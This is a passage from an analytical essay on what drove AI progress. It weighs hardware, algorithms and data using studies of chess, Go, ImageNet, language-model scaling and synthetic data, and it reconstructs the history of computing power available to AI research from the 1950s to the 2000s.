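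### How much of the progress came from hardware

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to measure the separate contributions of hardware and algorithms to progress in six areas: logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. Where the data allowed, she estimated what faster hardware alone would have achieved and attributed the rest to better algorithms. She found that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware.

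The chess estimate depends on experiments that held the program fixed. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his program Belle against each other that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra level added about 200 Elo points up to a rating of 2,000, and less beyond that. Searching one level deeper in the same time requires a machine about six times as fast, so a tenfold increase in speed added about 257 points at ratings below 2,000. In Go, doubling the computation added around 100 points, again with diminishing returns. Among Go programs of 2008, a better algorithm let MoGo, a leading program, play about as well with 64 simulated games per move as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024.

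Outside such experiments, the effects of better hardware and better software are hard to separate. On one Swedish rating list, almost all the progress between 2007 and 2013 came in a single jump at the end of 2008, when the association moved to much faster computers and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings on two other lists, whose hardware did not change, also jumped at about that time, so Grace concluded that both causes were at work. She estimates that hardware produced about half the overall progress in chess and Go, but says the data are very noisy. She also warns that people tend to keep records for problems on which progress is fast, and that abilities which are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones we care about.

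Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a larger role for hardware. They compared performance with computing power in five fields over several decades and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison using changes between successive observations instead of levels.

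| Field | Gain from ten times the computation | Variation explained, levels | Variation explained, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 37% |
| Temperature forecast, 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30°F | 73% | 3% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
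| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

The high figures in the third column are less informative than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily for decades will correlate. Suppose that a chess program gains *a* Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation and *s* points a year from better software, while computation grows by *c* factors of ten a year. Someone who plots rating against computation will find a gain per tenfold increase of

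*a* + *s*/*c*.

In the chess data *c* is 0.14. If the true effect of computation were 120 points and software added 17 points a year, the plot would give 120 + 17/0.14, or about 241 points, almost exactly what Thompson and colleagues found. Computation would appear to explain all the progress, although software had produced half of it. The same problem arises with money, data and the number of researchers, all of which can grow alongside computing power. A further problem in chess is that the paper measures computing power in positions examined per second, which a programmer can raise by making the code more efficient, without changing the hardware.

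Comparing changes in computation with changes in performance removes the trend they share. Unusually large increases in computation were only weakly associated with unusually large improvements, except in protein folding, where only four comparisons were possible. The paper calls this a strenuous test because it allows designers no time to adapt their software to a new machine. The two chess figures also come from samples of different sizes, but the drop from 88% to 3% means that most of the chess correlation came from computation and performance both rising over time.

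The estimate for oil exploration has the same weakness, more obviously. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per factor of ten should have raised the success rate by nearly 230 points. The statistical model avoids this impossible result by assuming that drilling gets harder, so that at a fixed level of computing power the success rate would fall by 14 points a year, or about 290 points over the period. Because each estimate depends on the other, neither means much alone.

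Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineering tests and spending decisions rather than on the correlations. The tests include running a weather model for two hours instead of the usual one to see whether the forecast improves, and organizations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines. This evidence is good reason to believe that computing power helps, but it doesn't establish how much of the historical gains came from computing power.

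For proteins, a controlled experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that computation accounts for a smaller share of the progress. The Rosetta@home project applied more computation to one fixed method by calculating more candidate structures for each protein. On the hardest proteins, ten times the computation raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100 according to the regression table, or by 3% according to the accompanying text. Either figure is less than half of the 6.7 points in the historical comparison, which covers five systems, including both versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. Other methods may use computation better than Rosetta does, but much of the historical gain probably came from new methods that arrived with bigger computers.

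A new method can also be the reason people buy more computing power. In 2006 Go programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many random continuations. The method was well suited to large machines, and by 2008 the developers of the Go program MoGo were running it on supercomputers. In a statistical comparison, the resulting improvement would be attributed to computing power, although nobody would have paid for the supercomputers without the algorithm.

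The game records give some support to Davidson's assumption that each proportional increase in computation brings similar progress. The computation used by chess programs grew about a hundred-millionfold between 1957 and 2019, and a straight line of 242 Elo points per factor of ten fits the whole period fairly well. The controlled experiments with Belle and the Go programs show diminishing returns instead, so improving software probably helped keep the historical line straight as the returns to speed fell. Equal steps in Elo also need not be equal steps toward general intelligence, since, as Grace cautions, progress that slows down on one scale speeds up on another.

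### The right kind of computer

The experiments so far treat computing power as a single quantity, but machines with the same nominal speed can be very different to use. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. On this account, neural networks lost for decades partly because computers were designed for other kinds of work.

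The digit experiment fits this explanation about as well as it fits Moravec's. Cireşan and colleagues explain why they could not just use a larger number of ordinary processors. Computers in a cluster would have spent too long waiting for messages from each other, the special instructions on a single processor could speed up the arithmetic at most fourfold, and the training images did not fit in the processor's fast memory. Graphics cards avoided these problems, but until 2007 programmers could use them for a calculation only by writing it as drawing operations. That year Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards. The 2010 result therefore depended on a three-year-old programming tool as well as a fortyfold increase in speed. Because the card changed both the kind and the amount of computing, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

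Moravec had met the opposite case in 1992, during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the maker of the CM-2, a computer with thousands of tiny processors linked in a grid. He tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot mapping program onto a machine with 4,096 processors. Because the program repeatedly had to line up two separate grids, the processors spent much of their time exchanging data, and he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He told Hanson that other laboratories had similar trouble and that their CM-2s stood mostly idle. Karpathy found a small modern example when he ran the 1989 network on an A100, a powerful graphics processor for data centers. It trained more slowly than on his laptop because the network was tiny and processed one image at a time.

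A forecaster who adds up the theoretical speed of past machines will therefore overstate how much computing power some methods could use. A history written around the methods that survived will also overstate how decisive computing power was for the field as a whole, because those methods were the ones that suited the hardware of their time. A different method might have gone further with less computation on machines better suited to it, but no experiment described here tests that.

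### Fields short of knowledge

The choice of fields introduces a similar bias. Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec had taken his examples from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they expected processing power to be the limit there. They preferred problems they thought were limited by a program's knowledge, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge that had to be encoded. If they were right, faster machines might not have helped them.

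The later statistics have the same problem. Moravec had described chess and oil exploration as exceptions because their prestige or profits gave them regular access to the largest computers, while most AI researchers made do with small ones. Both are among the five fields that Thompson and colleagues chose, as is weather forecasting, which has depended on supercomputers for decades. Evidence from fields that use this much computation can't establish what limited the others.

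Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could capture intelligence by reproducing only conscious thought. Most human intuition is unconscious, he wrote, and reproducing it would take trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. This partly conceded the objection, and Hanson asked whether faster hardware also set the pace for acquiring those terabytes. Moravec kept his general claim but agreed that bigger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it. Duch listed building huge knowledge bases among the problems that speed would not solve, and mentioned Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it down.

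Language models such as GPT-3 have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge by predicting the next word of their training text, without robots or hand-written facts. This supports Moravec on one point, since the computers of his time were far too slow to learn this way. At the 500 MIPS that he gave for AI programs in 1998, and counting one instruction as one FLOP, training GPT-3 would take about 19 million years. Even if software improved by a factor of 1,000, as it did in Hippke's chess programs, training would still take 19,000 years. This doesn't refute McCarthy, since people learn language from far less text, and the success of a method that needs this much computation doesn't rule out one that needs less.

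Hanson's objection is also partly right. Researchers who thought their programs lacked knowledge were correct, though many wrongly expected that people would have to encode it by hand. GPT-3 needed hundreds of billions of words of machine-readable text, which researchers in 1980 did not have, so even a fast enough computer could not have trained it then.

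## Testing whether datasets explain the breakthroughs better

Some researchers think that most advances in AI, not just language models, were held up by a lack of data, even though adequate algorithms had been published long before. If they are right, a forecaster who counts doublings of computation may be tracking the wrong input.

### Six breakthroughs and their delays

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, made this argument in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the website Edge. He counted how many years each of six celebrated advances came after its main algorithm and after its main dataset.

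| Advance | Main algorithm | Delay in years | Main dataset | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
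| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet labels objects almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |

The breakthroughs came an average of 18.2 years after their algorithms and 2.7 years after their datasets. Wissner-Gross inferred that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that deliberately building good ones might bring breakthroughs ten times faster.

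He dated the two columns differently. Each algorithm's age runs from its first publication, although the winning system used a later variant. Watson's documents count as one year old because they were updated in 2010, although Wikipedia, one of their sources, was nine years old by then. GoogLeNet's own design dates from 2014, so its algorithm would have no delay if he had dated it by its latest version, as he did Watson's documents.

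The comparison also has no column for hardware. Record-breaking systems usually run on recent machines, so the delays for hardware would probably be short too. Deep Blue used its grandmaster games mainly in the opening and owed its victory to fast search on specialized chips. A short delay shows only that an input became available shortly before the breakthrough, and if that was true of both fast computers and large datasets, the comparison can't separate their effects.

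Wissner-Gross also chose his cases after they had succeeded, which leaves out large datasets that led to nothing for years. His third row contains one. Google's 1.8 trillion tokens from 2005 were about six times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 fifteen years later, though the text may have needed more cleaning. The world in 2005 lacked a computer that could train so large a network on so much text. Until 2008, no machine was fast enough to train GPT-3 even in ten years. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2017. GPT-3 therefore came about fifteen years after the data and three years after the algorithm, which reverses his pattern.

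### The same methods with more text

Experiments that hold the method fixed and change the amount of data give better evidence. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted a better grammar checker and had to decide whether to improve the algorithm or collect more text. Their 2001 paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested programs on choosing between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label the right answers by hand, because a program can hide a word in well-edited text, guess it from the context, and check the guess against the original.

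In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained four simple learning programs to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". They gathered a billion words of text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem, and trained the programs on larger and larger portions. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, up to the full billion words. Letting several programs vote, a standard refinement, helped when text was scarce but reduced accuracy on the largest training sets.

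This regular gain resembles the one Davidson assumes for computation, but it comes from adding words of text rather than operations. Processing a thousand times as much text also takes roughly a thousand times as much computation, so the experiment increased both. It does show that hardware did not limit other researchers to small datasets. Most work on such problems in 2001 still used a million words or fewer, although hundreds of billions were online and an ordinary industrial laboratory could process a billion. Banko and Brill attributed this to the field's standard datasets and the cost of labeling text by hand.

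Eight years later, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), all at Google, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They pointed out that speech recognition and translation had succeeded before some easier tasks because people already transcribe and translate for their own purposes, which leaves millions of examples to learn from. Nobody routinely diagrams the grammar of sentences, and faster computers don't change that, so a program that learns to do it needs examples from paid experts.

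Halevy and colleagues also described a program that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the gap with pieces of other photographs. It worked badly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions. If such thresholds are common, most doublings of the data before a threshold bring little visible progress, unlike the steady gains on confusable words.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argued that a trillion-word collection could provide a complete model for some tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". McCarthy had similarly argued that the main obstacle with computers was not knowing how to program them. For translation, the paper favored memorizing enormous tables of phrases. Neural networks have since replaced that method, so translation needed better methods as well as more text.

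### What ImageNet and AlexNet each contributed

ImageNet is the usual example of a dataset that changed a field. Jia Deng and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and it grew to about 15 million pictures from the web. Paid workers sorted them into some 22,000 categories. Earlier labeled collections had mostly held tens of thousands of pictures. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1.2 million of ImageNet's pictures, in 1,000 categories, for training. A program could make five guesses about each test picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

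| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | System with hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE, also with hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives most of these figures and puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%. The 2011 result comes from the organizers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which also records that AlexNet's team reached an error rate of 15.3% in 2012 with extra ImageNet pictures. The runner-up's was 26.2%. All the entrants had the same 1.2 million pictures, so the dataset alone cannot explain a lead of about ten percentage points.

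AlexNet was a convolutional network, like the one LeCun trained on postal codes in 1989, and it learned by backpropagation, a method from the 1980s. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, a model then about two years old. It used roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, counting 90 passes through the pictures at about 4 billion operations per picture. A computer running at 500 MIPS, Moravec's figure for 1998, would have needed about 29 years.

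Some of the ideas were recent, however. AlexNet's units output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A small test network with these units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with the older kind, so the technique saved computation. The 1.2 million labeled pictures were too few to train AlexNet on their own. Random cropping and mirroring partly made up for the shortage by turning each picture into 2,048 overlapping variants. Without these variants, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote, the network would have overfitted, meaning it would have learned the peculiarities of its training pictures instead of what distinguishes the categories, and they would have had to use a much smaller network.

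The credit can't be divided by removing one input at a time, because by that test each input deserves nearly all of it and the shares add up to far more than 100%. Without ImageNet, the network would have overfitted badly. Without graphics cards, each training run would have taken about seven months, assuming the fortyfold difference in speed that Cireşan and colleagues found for digit recognition. Without backpropagation, there would have been no way to train the network. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that the deep networks of the 1980s had lacked both labeled data and computation.

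The contest also contributed, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives it more credit than the dataset alone. A ten-point lead on a public test made neural networks harder to dismiss. At about that time, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

Using about a hundred vision models, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) attributed roughly 45% of later progress on ImageNet to computation, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. It calculated these shares with Shapley values, which average what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added. This keeps the shares from totaling more than 100%, but they still depend on how much each input changed. The contest kept its training set fixed, and some pairs of models did not differ in data,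 so data was likely to receive a low share no matter how essential ImageNet was.

### How computation and data grow together

For language models there is a simple formula that connects computation to data. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about

*C* = 6*ND* FLOP.

Training uses about six operations per weight for each token: one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations to calculate the correction. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with Davidson's figure.

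The formula doesn't specify how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a result now called Chinchilla, after their model. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the earlier advice relied on small models and on a count that left out some of their weights.

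People usually summarize the Chinchilla result as 20 tokens per weight. Then *D* = 20*N* and *C* = 120*N*², which gives the following combinations.

| Training compute, FLOP | Weights | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 20 trillion |
| 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 10 trillion | 200 trillion |

The amount of training text grows with the square root of computation, so a hundred times the computation goes with ten times the text. A forecaster who knows the computation can therefore work out the amount of text without counting it separately. Actual growth has been close to this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold, compared with 2.2-fold under the square-root relationship.

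Developers have not always followed the rule. By the Chinchilla ratio, GPT-3's computing budget would have suited a model with about 51 billion weights trained on about a trillion tokens, more than three times as much text as GPT-3 used. But Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's saves less than a factor of ten in computation across much of the range that developers use. That is a small distortion in a history where computation grew by many factors of ten.

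More recent practice weakens the link further. Developers now train smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because smaller models cost less to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that they use up to 100 times more. If that means 100 times as many tokens per weight, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with 100 billion weights on 200 trillion tokens, ten times as much text as in the table for the same computation.

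The supply of text is also finite. Most of the public collections that Patel and Han studied are selections from one archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and better selection can extract only so much from it. Patel and Han report that training dozens of times on a more strictly selected dataset works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Once a developer has used most of the useful text, computation can keep doubling while new human data doesn't, and computation begins to overstate progress as a proxy.

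### How much of the recent progress is better data

The quality of training data has changed as well as its amount, and a count of operations doesn't measure quality. When more computation can't explain an improvement, forecasters often credit better algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks most of this improvement comes from better data. He observes that Qwen3, a Chinese model of 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better, which he attributes to a larger set of training data that is much closer to the tasks in the tests. Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience in the field, without detailed evidence, and he proposed testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data.

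Patel and Han ran a small version of this experiment in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

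If the two gains were fully independent, using both would cut the computation needed 44-fold. Patel and Han put the combined improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. By this measure, the new recipe adds little once the new text is used. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding separate effects for recipe and text explains 88% of the variation in scores, but that does not mean the savings in computation multiply.

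The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the older, smaller OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks reward ordinary English prose. The largest training runs now use about ten million times as much computation as these experiments. Small models may benefit more from carefully selected data, since they have little capacity to waste. Patel and Han think new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

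Gundlach and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. An earlier study had estimated that language models came to use computation 22,000 times more efficiently between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360, mostly from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. They put the gain from better data at no more than threefold, and left it out of the total because it was too uncertain. One group has claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset, but most of the older web collections it compared were within a factor of three of each other.

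The disagreement comes mainly from the dates. Patel and Han start with GPT-2 in 2019, after the transformer had arrived, and both studies find that design changes since then have reduced the computation needed by only a single-digit factor. "Mostly data" therefore plausibly describes the years after 2019 at small scale, but it describes the whole decade poorly. The transformer's advantage also grows with the size of the run, from about eightfold in the smallest experiments to a few hundredfold with the amounts of computation used in 2023, though Gundlach and colleagues reached the larger figure by extrapolating from very small networks. If they are right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress needed more computation to have its effect.

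### When computation produces the data

A developer who runs short of human text can have a model write more. In a 2024 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy described this as a staircase, in which each model helps prepare the training data for the next. He said models must get larger before they can get smaller.

Copying a large model into a small one is the simplest case. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, for about 3% of its training computation. The 3% leaves out the computation that trained BERT, so it overstates the saving. The usual measure of training compute has the same gap whenever a developer uses one model to prepare data for another.

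Banko and Brill had already found a limit to this kind of bootstrapping. They trained ten versions of a program on a million correctly labeled words, had them label more text, and kept only the labels all ten agreed on. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the additional text reached 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. Training on a billion correctly labeled words gave 98.8%. When they kept every machine-made label instead of only the unanimous ones, accuracy at 500 million words fell to 76%. The programs were learning from their own mistakes, and extra computation only added to those mistakes.

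Reinforcement learning avoids this problem when something outside the model, such as a test or a game score, shows which attempts succeeded. This was true of Wissner-Gross's Atari example, because the Arcade Learning Environment is a set of playable games instead of a fixed collection of examples. The program could make as much data as it had computation to play. For tasks like these, computation is a good measure of data because it produces the data.

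People still have to supply the tasks and the checks. Millidge describes developers paying doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers, and commissioning exact copies of popular websites for models to practice on. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such practice environments. The method also needs a model good enough to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. Millidge expects AGI a little later because of the reliance on experts, since a system that needed them to cover every skill by hand would still be unable to learn for itself.

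Patel and Han did not test synthetic data and consider its value an open question. Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the best explanation. A count based on the largest training run would have shown almost no trials that year.

### When compute can stand in for data

Compute is a fair proxy for data when more data is cheap to obtain and developers increase both together, as they did with web text from about 2020. It also works for games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate examples and check them. It is a poor proxy when examples have to come from paid experts or from robots handling real objects. It was also a poor proxy for language before there was much digital text, because doubling computation in 1965, for example, did not provide any more text to learn from.

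A forecaster could instead count each major new dataset as one trial, but nobody keeps a list of the datasets that failed. All six datasets on Wissner-Gross's list were successes, so the list can't be used to estimate how often a new dataset leads to a breakthrough. ImageNet and a few thousand parsed sentences also shouldn't count as equal attempts at AGI.

A better definition, modeled on Davidson's, counts each 1% increase in the largest training set as a trial. Even then, the result depends on whether one counts the data that exists or the data in use. The Brown Corpus of the 1960s had a million English words, and Google's 2006 collection had a trillion, about 20 doublings in forty years. But most language researchers in 2001 still trained on a million words or fewer, so a count of the text they used would show almost no growth for most of that time.

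If text had always doubled once for every two doublings of computation, counting doublings of text instead would give the same probability of AGI. Davidson's 59 past doublings of computation and the 11 he cautiously expected by 2036 would become 29.5 and 5.5 doublings of text, each with a larger chance of success. The two methods disagree only when data and computation stop growing together. If human text levels off while training runs keep growing, only the count based on computation keeps adding trials. A forecaster who still uses computation then assumes that synthetic data and reinforcement learning can replace the missing text.

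## Reconstructing the computing power available to AI research, 1950s to 2000s

Nobody kept a running total of the computation that AI researchers used before about 2010, so counting doublings since the 1950s means rebuilding the series from other records. Moravec listed the machines that AI laboratories owned and their speeds, and found that the power available to a typical AI program hardly changed between 1960 and 1990. Later researchers estimated how many operations it took to train well-known learning programs, and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months, which would make 17 doublings in those thirty years.

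### The machines in the laboratories

The table follows Moravec's account of what AI researchers worked on in each period.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Main users | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Similar to a 1990s supercomputer | A few AI centers | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A laboratory | Much the same |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | Aging equipment | A laboratory | Just under 1 MIPS |
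| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | A research group | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | One researcher | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | One researcher | 1 MIPS |

In the late 1950s the few AI centers had some of the world's largest computers, because the American government hoped for quick results such as automatic translation from Russian. The first programs disappointed, but after Sputnik the government feared another Soviet surprise and kept paying for medium-sized machines. Support fell sharply in the 1970s as the Vietnam War ended. Some money returned in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were competing for it.

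At each stage researchers bought a cheaper machine of about the same speed instead of a faster one at the old price. Moravec (1998) calls this dilution in *The big freeze*, a chart from his book *Robot*, and says that the growing number of machines and falling funding absorbed all the gains in efficiency. He estimates that computer power in general grew 100,000-fold over the same thirty years. He also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

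The freeze ended when the price of a 1 MIPS computer fell to $1,000. Laboratories had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so as prices kept falling they bought faster machines instead. Individual programs had about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, the caption to a later version of the chart, gives a figure of 1,000 MIPS by 2000, which is ten doublings from 1 MIPS in ten years.

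Moravec seriously limits his account by giving no figures for the number of people using each machine. If twenty people shared a PDP-10 in 1975 and each had a Sun-3 ten years later, no single program would run much faster, but each researcher could do about twenty times as much computing in a year. The field as a whole probably gained more than that. The price of a 1 MIPS machine fell from millions of dollars to a thousand, so even a tenth of the old budget would have bought at least a hundred times as much total speed. Moravec's plateau therefore describes the speed of one program and is a poor measure of the computation used by the whole field.

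### Chess and the Connection Machine

When Hanson asked whether any AI researchers had used faster machines, Moravec replied that only a handful of supercomputers existed, most of them in nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency. Even the national weather service had to settle for cheaper computers. The money AI groups had spent on computers over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer.

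Chess was the main public exception, because a winning program was good advertising. From 1960 on, IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored chess programs. Some of the programs ran on Control Data and Cray machines that were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. Moravec reports that the number of move sequences a chess program could explore rose about ten-million-fold in forty years. That is 23 doublings, or one every 21 months, a pace most of AI did not match.

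But the chess machines on his chart are not quite comparable with the others. He plotted each special-purpose machine at the power a general-purpose computer would need to imitate it. This puts Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, but most of that power came from chips that could only play chess. For any other task it had only about 1,000 MIPS, twice what he gives for ordinary AI programs a year later.

Special hardware did much less for other kinds of AI. Robotics groups repeatedly tried to build cheap supercomputers for vision, and usually took about five years to get the hardware and software working. By then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. The Connection Machine CM-2 was an especially large effort of this kind, and a handful of AI laboratories received one. Moravec could never get more than about 40 MIPS out of it, and two ordinary workstations would have run his program just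 as well. The more flexible CM-5 cost a few million dollars, too much for any AI project that he knew of.

A reconstruction based on manufacturers' specifications would therefore show a jump in computing power that never reached most AI programs. It would also miss some of the computation researchers used. Moravec, for example, ran learning programs for weeks on a few dozen workstations at a time while their owners were on holiday.

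### Putting different machines on one scale

The speeds in such a list come from machines with different designs, so they need a common measure. MIPS looks like a physical quantity, but it depends on the program. A processor's clock ticks at a fixed rate and each instruction takes a certain number of ticks, so

MIPS = clock rate / (ticks per instruction × 1,000,000).

A processor that ticks ten million times a second runs at 10 MIPS if every instruction takes one tick, and at 2 MIPS if instructions take five on average. Instructions also differ in how much they do. The economist William Nordhaus had to deal with this problem throughout *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices, from hand calculation to the computers of 2006. He points out that some processors have 200 to 400 different instructions and others only 30 to 50. A processor with fewer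 may need several instructions for work that one with more does in a single instruction.

The usual way to compare computers is to choose a reference machine and measure how much faster others run the same programs. By convention, the VAX 11/780 counts as 1 MIPS. In the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS was still very sensitive to the choice of test program and to processor design. Moravec answered that he took his figures for recent machines from several standard sets of test programs, whose results usually agreed within a factor of two.

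No such tests exist for the oldest computers. For them Moravec devised a formula that needs only basic specifications:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8).

The numerator estimates how much information one instruction handles, and the denominator is the average time per instruction, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. By this formula, a computer that adds in 1 microsecond and multiplies in 9 takes an average of 2 microseconds per instruction. But training a neural network takes about as many multiplications as additions, which would raise the average to 5 microseconds, so the formula would overstate the computer's speed for that work by a factor of 2.5.

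Linking different measures over many decades could let small errors build up. Nordhaus checked this by having a colleague time a modern Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. With those times, Moravec's formula rated the computer at 470 billion times the speed of hand calculation, while Nordhaus's linked index gave 410 billion, so the linking added little error for plain arithmetic.

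Converting MIPS to FLOP/s adds another error, since many instructions do no arithmetic. Nordhaus's figures imply a rough exchange rate of about three instructions per FLOP. He puts the 1 MIPS VAX at about 150 million units of computer power, where hand calculation is one unit, so each instruction per second is worth 150 units. He values one FLOP per second at roughly 475 units. The ratio was similar on the IBM 704, which could do about 12,000 floating-point additions or about 40,000 simpler instructions a second. The close agreement is partly luck, because Nordhaus intended the 475-unit figure for supercomputers of 2006. The ratio on other machines can be much higher or lower. A computer without floating-point circuits needs many instructions for one FLOP, while a graphics card can perform many FLOP with a single instruction.

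These conversions cast doubt on the early part of Moravec's plateau. The 704 ran 40,000 instructions a second, or 0.04 MIPS, which is too slow to count as a good fraction of 1 MIPS. His own chart also shows AI computers rising from about 0.1 to 1 MIPS around 1960. It is safer to apply the plateau only to the years from the PDP-10 to 1990.

Nordhaus's data support Moravec's explanation of it, though. If the VAX counts as 1 MIPS, the median computer in Nordhaus's sample ran at about 0.02 MIPS in the 1960s, 0.5 in the 1970s and 1 in the 1980s. AI laboratories therefore started with machines much faster than the median and ended up with ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the 1980s sample includes many small personal computers, which pull the median down.

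### Estimates from training runs

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the number of operations in the final training run of each of 123 "milestone" systems. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, report experimental results and improve on the best previous work. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance.

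Excluding a few systems that used unusually little computation leaves 19 from the years 1952 to 2009. Training compute in this group doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 16.2 to 31.3 months. That interval is wide enough to allow anywhere from 22 to 42 doublings over the 57 years. Among the ten systems that set a new record for training compute, the doubling time was similar, at 19.9 months.

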